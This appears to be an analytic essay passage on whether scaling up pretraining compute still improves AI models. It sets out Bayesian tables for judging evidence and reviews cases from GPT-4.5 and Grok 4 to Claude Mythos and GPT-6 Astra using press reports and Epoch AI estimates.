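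### Whether these conditions make scaling unfalsifiable

Supporters of scaling can blame a disappointing result on too small an increase in compute, poor data or a badly executed run. If they offer these explanations only after the result is known, critics can fairly object that no result would ever count against scaling. A testable claim specifies the increase and the expected gain, such as "A 15-fold increase in compute will add about 9 ECI points with the same methods and post-training", rather than saying that scaling will eventually work at some unstated size. Whoever makes the claim should also say beforehand which faults would invalidate the test.

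The conditions must also apply to successes. If a developer changes the training text, adds RL and increases compute at the same time, any improvement in the model is weak evidence that the compute was responsible. Someone who dismisses a disappointing model because its methods were different can't use an impressive model whose methods also changed as proof.

A result can also be informative without being decisive. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the return on compute has halved and an 80 per cent chance that it is unchanged. A new model then performs either exactly as expected if the return has halved or exactly as expected from the old trend. The table shows the forecaster's updated probability of a halved return in each case, calculated using Bayes' rule with the same assumptions as before and normally distributed errors.

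| Increase in compute | s/b = 0.2, gain is half the prediction | s/b = 0.2, gain is as predicted | s/b = 0.5, gain is half the prediction | s/b = 0.5, gain is as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 26 per cent | 15 per cent | 21 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 4.6 times | 33 per cent | 11 per cent | 22 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 15 times | 68 per cent | 3 per cent | 26 per cent | 15 per cent |
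| 60 times | 97 per cent | Under 1 per cent | 36 per cent | 10 per cent |

A threefold increase in compute should change a forecaster's estimate only slightly, whether the result is good or bad. The 2027 models, with 4.6 times the compute, are the first that could change it noticeably, if the comparison is good. A disappointing result from them would raise the probability of a halved return to compute from 20 to 33 per cent. Because a halved return would lower the ECI forecast for 2028 by about 5 points, the expected value would fall by only 0.6 points. It would fall by about 2.3 points if a well-controlled comparison at 15 times the compute were disappointing.

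Other signs may come earlier. The best is a series of smaller models that fall further below the predicted trend as their size increases, because their developer can repeat the runs and look for faults. If this pattern were five times as likely when the return has halved as when it has not, seeing it would raise the probability of a halved return from 20 to 56 per cent. Few companies publish such results, though. Similar shortfalls at two or three developers with different data and methods would also be strong evidence, since a single mistake could not explain them all.

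A slowdown in the ECI is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues used simulated scores to test how quickly their method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. With moderate noise it took two to three months, but the method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. They did not test it on slowdowns. If the false positive rate were the same for those, the method would be at most 2.6 times as likely to detect a slowdown when there was one as when there was not. A detection would then raise a 20 per cent probability of a real slowdown to at most 40 per cent. Even a real slowdown might come from slower growth in compute or weaker progress in methods, so the probability of a halved return should rise by less.

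Cancelled data centres, smaller flagship models and higher prices are weak evidence about the scaling law, since a company may have commercial reasons for all of them. They should instead lower the forecast of compute. If cancellations reduced the 2028 run from 2e28 to 1e28 FLOP, the expected ECI gain from raw compute would fall by 2.4 points, even without a negative result about scaling. That is about as much as it would fall after the 15-fold disappointment.

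## Applying the test to the models of 2024 to 2026

None of the best-known successes and disappointments of these years meets all the conditions for a fair test. Developers seldom disclosed their compute, never published their predictions in advance and usually changed several things at once. The table classifies each case. Its ratios come from the outside estimates used earlier, and the last two are especially uncertain.

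| Case | Training compute relative to an earlier model | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Orion, as reported in 2024 | Not known at the time | None, because the model was unfinished |
| Claude 3.5 Opus, as reported in 2024 | Unknown | Possible shortfall in abilities, without figures |
| GPT-4.5 | 10 times GPT-4, 2 to 5 times GPT-4o | Abilities improved but did not justify the price |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | More than 3 times GPT-4 | None, because Meta did not release it |
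| Grok 4 | 1.1 times Grok 3 | None for pretraining |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | None, because OpenAI did not attempt a larger run |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 9 times Claude Opus 4 | Success, cause unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 to 16 times GPT-4.5 | Success, cause unclear |

### Orion and its rivals

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within days of each other that larger models were disappointing their developers. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the first report, from The Information. According to that report, OpenAI employees who had tried Orion found it better than earlier models, but it improved on them by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at programming.

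A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. According to the report, Google's next version of Gemini was below internal expectations, and Anthropic had found Claude 3.5 Opus better than the previous version, but by less than its size and cost should have brought. The third report, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), from Reuters, quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

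Comparing Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 set too high a standard. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, while Orion, which became GPT-4.5, probably used 10 times as much as GPT-4. Bloomberg's sources made a fairer comparison, with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and still found Orion's improvement smaller. But they measured it from OpenAI's 2024 models, which were already better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had not yet finished Orion's post-training. Two of the sources blamed Orion's weak programming partly on a lack of code to train on, so the run may not have met the test's condition of having enough data.

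The report on Claude 3.5 Opus is closer to a negative result, because it implies that the model fell short of Anthropic's prediction. But the report relies on one anonymous source, gives no numbers, and doesn't distinguish a shortfall in ability from a poor return on the money spent.

The companies' leaders disputed the conclusion more than the facts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall". Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that scaling laws were only empirical regularities and that he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain. The research firm SemiAnalysis dismissed the reports as based on noisy leaks and pointed to the money going into data centres, such as the 400,000 chips Amazon was preparing for Anthropic at a cost of $6.5 billion. That spending shows that companies expected to need more compute, but not how they expected to use it. An investor quoted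 by Hu and Tong expected the main use to shift from huge pretraining clusters to inference.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) attributes the model to more compute and data along with innovations in architecture and optimisation, so even its developer did not present it as a test of compute alone. The announcement compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

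| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

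GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It gained 24 points on factual questions but only 7 on software repair, which fits the earlier leaks about programming. The much cheaper o3-mini was far ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and software repair. Users also had trouble noticing the improvement. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* points out that the two strengths OpenAI emphasised, fewer invented facts and better emotional intelligence, are hard to judge by trying the model out. In OpenAI's own comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o 57 to 63 per cent of the time.

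Epoch AI found that scores on the hardest subset of GPQA rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which allows a rough check. GPT-4.5 used two to five times GPT-4o's compute, so on this trend it should have scored 4 to 8 points higher, but it scored 18 points higher. It also scored 38 points above the 33 per cent that Epoch AI lists for a 2023 version of GPT-4, with ten times the compute. Improved methods probably explain much of the excess over the trend, and individual models scatter around it by 5 to 8 points.

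The same difficulty affects the blogger tmychow's extrapolation from Meta's Llama 3 models, which put GPT-4.5 on or above the line. One version of the calculation starts from GPT-4 and multiplies the tenfold increase in compute by an assumed fourfold gain in efficiency each year, or 16-fold over two years. Better methods therefore account for more than half of the expected improvement, measured in orders of magnitude. A reader of the post added that post-training had also become more effective, and perhaps more focused on the tests in question.

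A comparison of predicted and actual loss would avoid most of these problems, and OpenAI has said that it made one. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* quotes Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, as saying that OpenAI projects each model's performance from all the models it trained before, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for the next order of magnitude. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reproduces parts of a talk in which the model's developers said that loss on unseen text remained predictable. They preferred to measure it on OpenAI's internal code, which they knew was not in the training data. They also said that, in some respects, data had begun to limit them more than compute.

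If this is accurate, GPT-4.5 supports the scaling law. But OpenAI published neither the predicted loss nor the actual loss, and it had an interest in presenting its largest model as a success.

GPT-4.5 failed commercially. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o according to *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025). The company warned at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers, and about six weeks later it announced the withdrawal. *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces a notice recommending GPT-4.1 instead, which did better on several benchmarks, responded faster and cost less. One user replied that GPT-4.5 was far better and worth the higher price, but apparently too few customers were willing to pay it.

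Lockwood calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" because its quality did not justify the cost of running it. That is an argument about value for money, and it would hold even if the model's loss had exactly matched the prediction.

The disappointment over GPT-4.5 should have changed a forecast only slightly. Suppose someone gave a 20 per cent chance that the return on compute had halved, and GPT-4.5 then delivered only half the expected gain. For a tenfold step between models with somewhat different methods (an s/b of 0.5), the calculation from the previous section raises that chance to 24 per cent. A gain exactly as predicted would have lowered it to 16 per cent, so neither result would have justified concluding that scaling had stopped working or that it would continue.

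### Behemoth, Grok 4 and GPT-5

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025 as the largest model in the Llama 4 family but never released it. Epoch AI notes that it used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming competitors' best models on benchmarks. That comparison mostly tests whether Meta's methods were as good as its competitors'. A test of scaling would have to compare Behemoth with smaller Llama 4 models given the same data and post-training, and with a prediction of its performance based on their results.

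Grok 4 seems a better test because xAI released it and used so much compute. Transformer doubts claims that Grok 4's training reached 1e27 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates about 5e26. That is about three times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4, yet reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better. At the rate of return measured in the Llama families, three times the compute should add about 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek gained almost 7 points from post-training alone, so a modest weakness in xAI's methods could have cancelled the whole advantage. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

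Comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3 avoids differences between companies, since xAI trained both, but there is almost no increase in compute to test. Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute differ by only about 10 per cent, and much of Grok 4's training was reinforcement learning (RL). The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of RL at xAI than about larger pretraining runs.

GPT-5 shows that progress on some measures no longer depended on larger training runs. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5's 50 per cent time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, while GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. Both gains fit the longer trend, although the earlier one came with about 100 times the compute and the later one with less than 10 times. Because GPT-5 is not a test of larger runs, neither its good results nor its small size is evidence for or against pretraining.

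### The sceptics' best case and the reply

The strongest case against pretraining rests on what OpenAI expected and did rather than on benchmark scores. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but the model never showed the broad leap in performance that people would have expected from the name. OpenAI first wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then deleted the line within hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, called the model "a nothing burger". Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and regarded this as a disaster.

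OpenAI then withdrew GPT-4.5 and focused on smaller models. This is a problem for supporters of scaling whether or not GPT-4.5 had the same post-training as GPT-4o. If it did, a very expensive increase in pretraining produced only a modest improvement. If it didn't, OpenAI apparently didn't think its most expensive model was worth that effort.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.5 by combining new techniques with the kinds of fine-tuning and human feedback it had used for GPT-4o, so the comparison between the two models is reasonably fair. GPT-4.5's gains in knowledge and science are real but modest for the price. However, GPT-4.5 lacked the RL that turns a model into a reasoning model. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI hinted it might add this later, so sceptics can fairly ask why GPT-5 used a smaller base model instead.

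Epoch AI gives practical reasons besides the extra time and compute that RL takes on a larger model. Post-training on this scale required designing many experiments and collecting a lot of good data, which took time. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming and some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. The cost of serving a large model may also have mattered, though Epoch AI is unsure how much, since OpenAI could have distilled it into a smaller one.

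Epoch AI's illustrative costs show why companies shifted spending toward post-training. Tripling a post-training budget of $2 million costs an extra $4 million, while tripling a pretraining budget of $200 million costs an extra $400 million. If both improve the model by the same amount, a company will choose the first even when pretraining works as predicted. Longer reasoning looked equally attractive. According to Hu and Tong, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The example helps explain the enthusiasm for longer reasoning, though poker is a poor guide to language models.

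The reply convincingly explains OpenAI's choice, but it doesn't show that returns to pretraining held up, because a company would have made the same choice if they had fallen. The two views imply different later choices by developers. If pretraining was only temporarily the more expensive option, developers should have returned to it once RL was costly too. If larger base models had stopped being useful, developers would have had little reason to build them even with many more chips. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected a return to pretraining in 2025, writing that it was waiting for reasoning to catch up. Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6 was similar, and You expected the first pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP in 2027.

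### Claude Mythos

As far as outsiders can tell, developers did return to larger runs in 2026. Vladimir Nesov's unconfirmed estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Claude Mythos Preview, would mean that pretraining reached that scale a year earlier than You expected. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run. This counts against the claim that the industry had given up on pretraining and suggests two leading companies considered the returns worth paying for.

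Supporters of scaling go further and credit larger pretraining with the quality of the Mythos models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162 on the ECI, 12 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 seven months earlier. If Fable 5 shares its base model with Mythos 5, and Opus 4.5 had a base the size of Opus 4's, pretraining compute grew about ninefold from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. At 8 points per tenfold increase, that growth should add 7 or 8 points, which leaves 4 or 5 for better methods. This split is plausible, but a return of 5 points per tenfold increase, with a larger contribution from methods, would be equally plausible.

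The timing of the gains is also weak evidence of a revival. Opus 4.6 came about three months after Opus 4.5 and scored 5 points higher, and Fable 5 came about four months later and scored another 7 points higher. Supporters of scaling often assume that the models up to Opus 4.6 shared a base model and that Mythos was the first new one. If so, Anthropic's models improved at almost the same pace before and after the larger pretraining run. The new base may have been needed to keep up that pace, but the scores cannot show this.

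According to a summary by Clawdbytes (2026), Marcus made a related objection in May 2026, arguing that much of Mythos's improvement came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters, formal verification systems and test harnesses, rather than from a larger model. He also relied on an analysis by Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's internal ECI scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found Mythos on the same trend as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On this view, Mythos showed no sudden leap that could be attributed to pretraining.

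Naam's comparison is a useful correction to claims of a leap, and the public scores are mostly consistent with it. The best score rose by 12 points in the ten months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5, which matches the trend of 14 points a year. Progress appears to have sped up if the comparison starts from Opus 4.5 instead, because that model scored no higher than GPT-5 but came out three months later, so the same 12 points took only seven months.

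The trend already includes the effect of growing compute, so being on it doesn't show that the added pretraining failed. If pretraining compute grows 3.5 times a year and each tenfold increase adds 8 points, compute contributes about 4 of the 14 points gained each year. If the return on compute had halved, the best models would have gained about 12 points in a year instead of 14. That difference is too small to distinguish from measurement error and the effects of changes in method. Marcus's observation is therefore evidence against an acceleration, but it provides almost no evidence about the return on compute.

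By the same standard of comparison, tools explain the gain only if Mythos had better tools than the older models in the same tests, or used its tools better for reasons unrelated to pretraining. A stronger base model might itself be better at using a code interpreter. Separating these possibilities would require testing old and new models with identical tools, and again with none.

METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This is stronger evidence against the idea that pretraining explains the pace of progress. Larger runs could still account for a steady part of that progress, with the use of AI in research accounting for the acceleration.

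### GPT-6 Astra

For OpenAI, we have evidence about loss as well as abilities. Pachocki's chart shows a very large fall in prediction error during 2026, after little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. We would expect a long flat stretch if OpenAI was relying on smaller base models and improving them through post-training. The later fall is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining plateaued in 2024, at least if that means prediction could no longer improve.

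The same chart is awkward for supporters of scaling because it plots loss against dates rather than compute, so it cannot show whether the steps from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and on to Astra lie on one curve. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as a successful tenfold step in 2025, but the public learned only in general terms how far its prediction error had fallen.

Astra's estimated compute is 4 to 16 times that of GPT-4.5. A 4-fold increase would be too small to detect a halved return, even in a perfectly controlled comparison. When two models have nearly identical methods, detecting a halved return requires a 14-fold increase, which only the high end of the estimate exceeds. The methods behind Astra and GPT-4.5 differ more than that, since OpenAI trained Astra more than a year later, on newer chips and with newer techniques.
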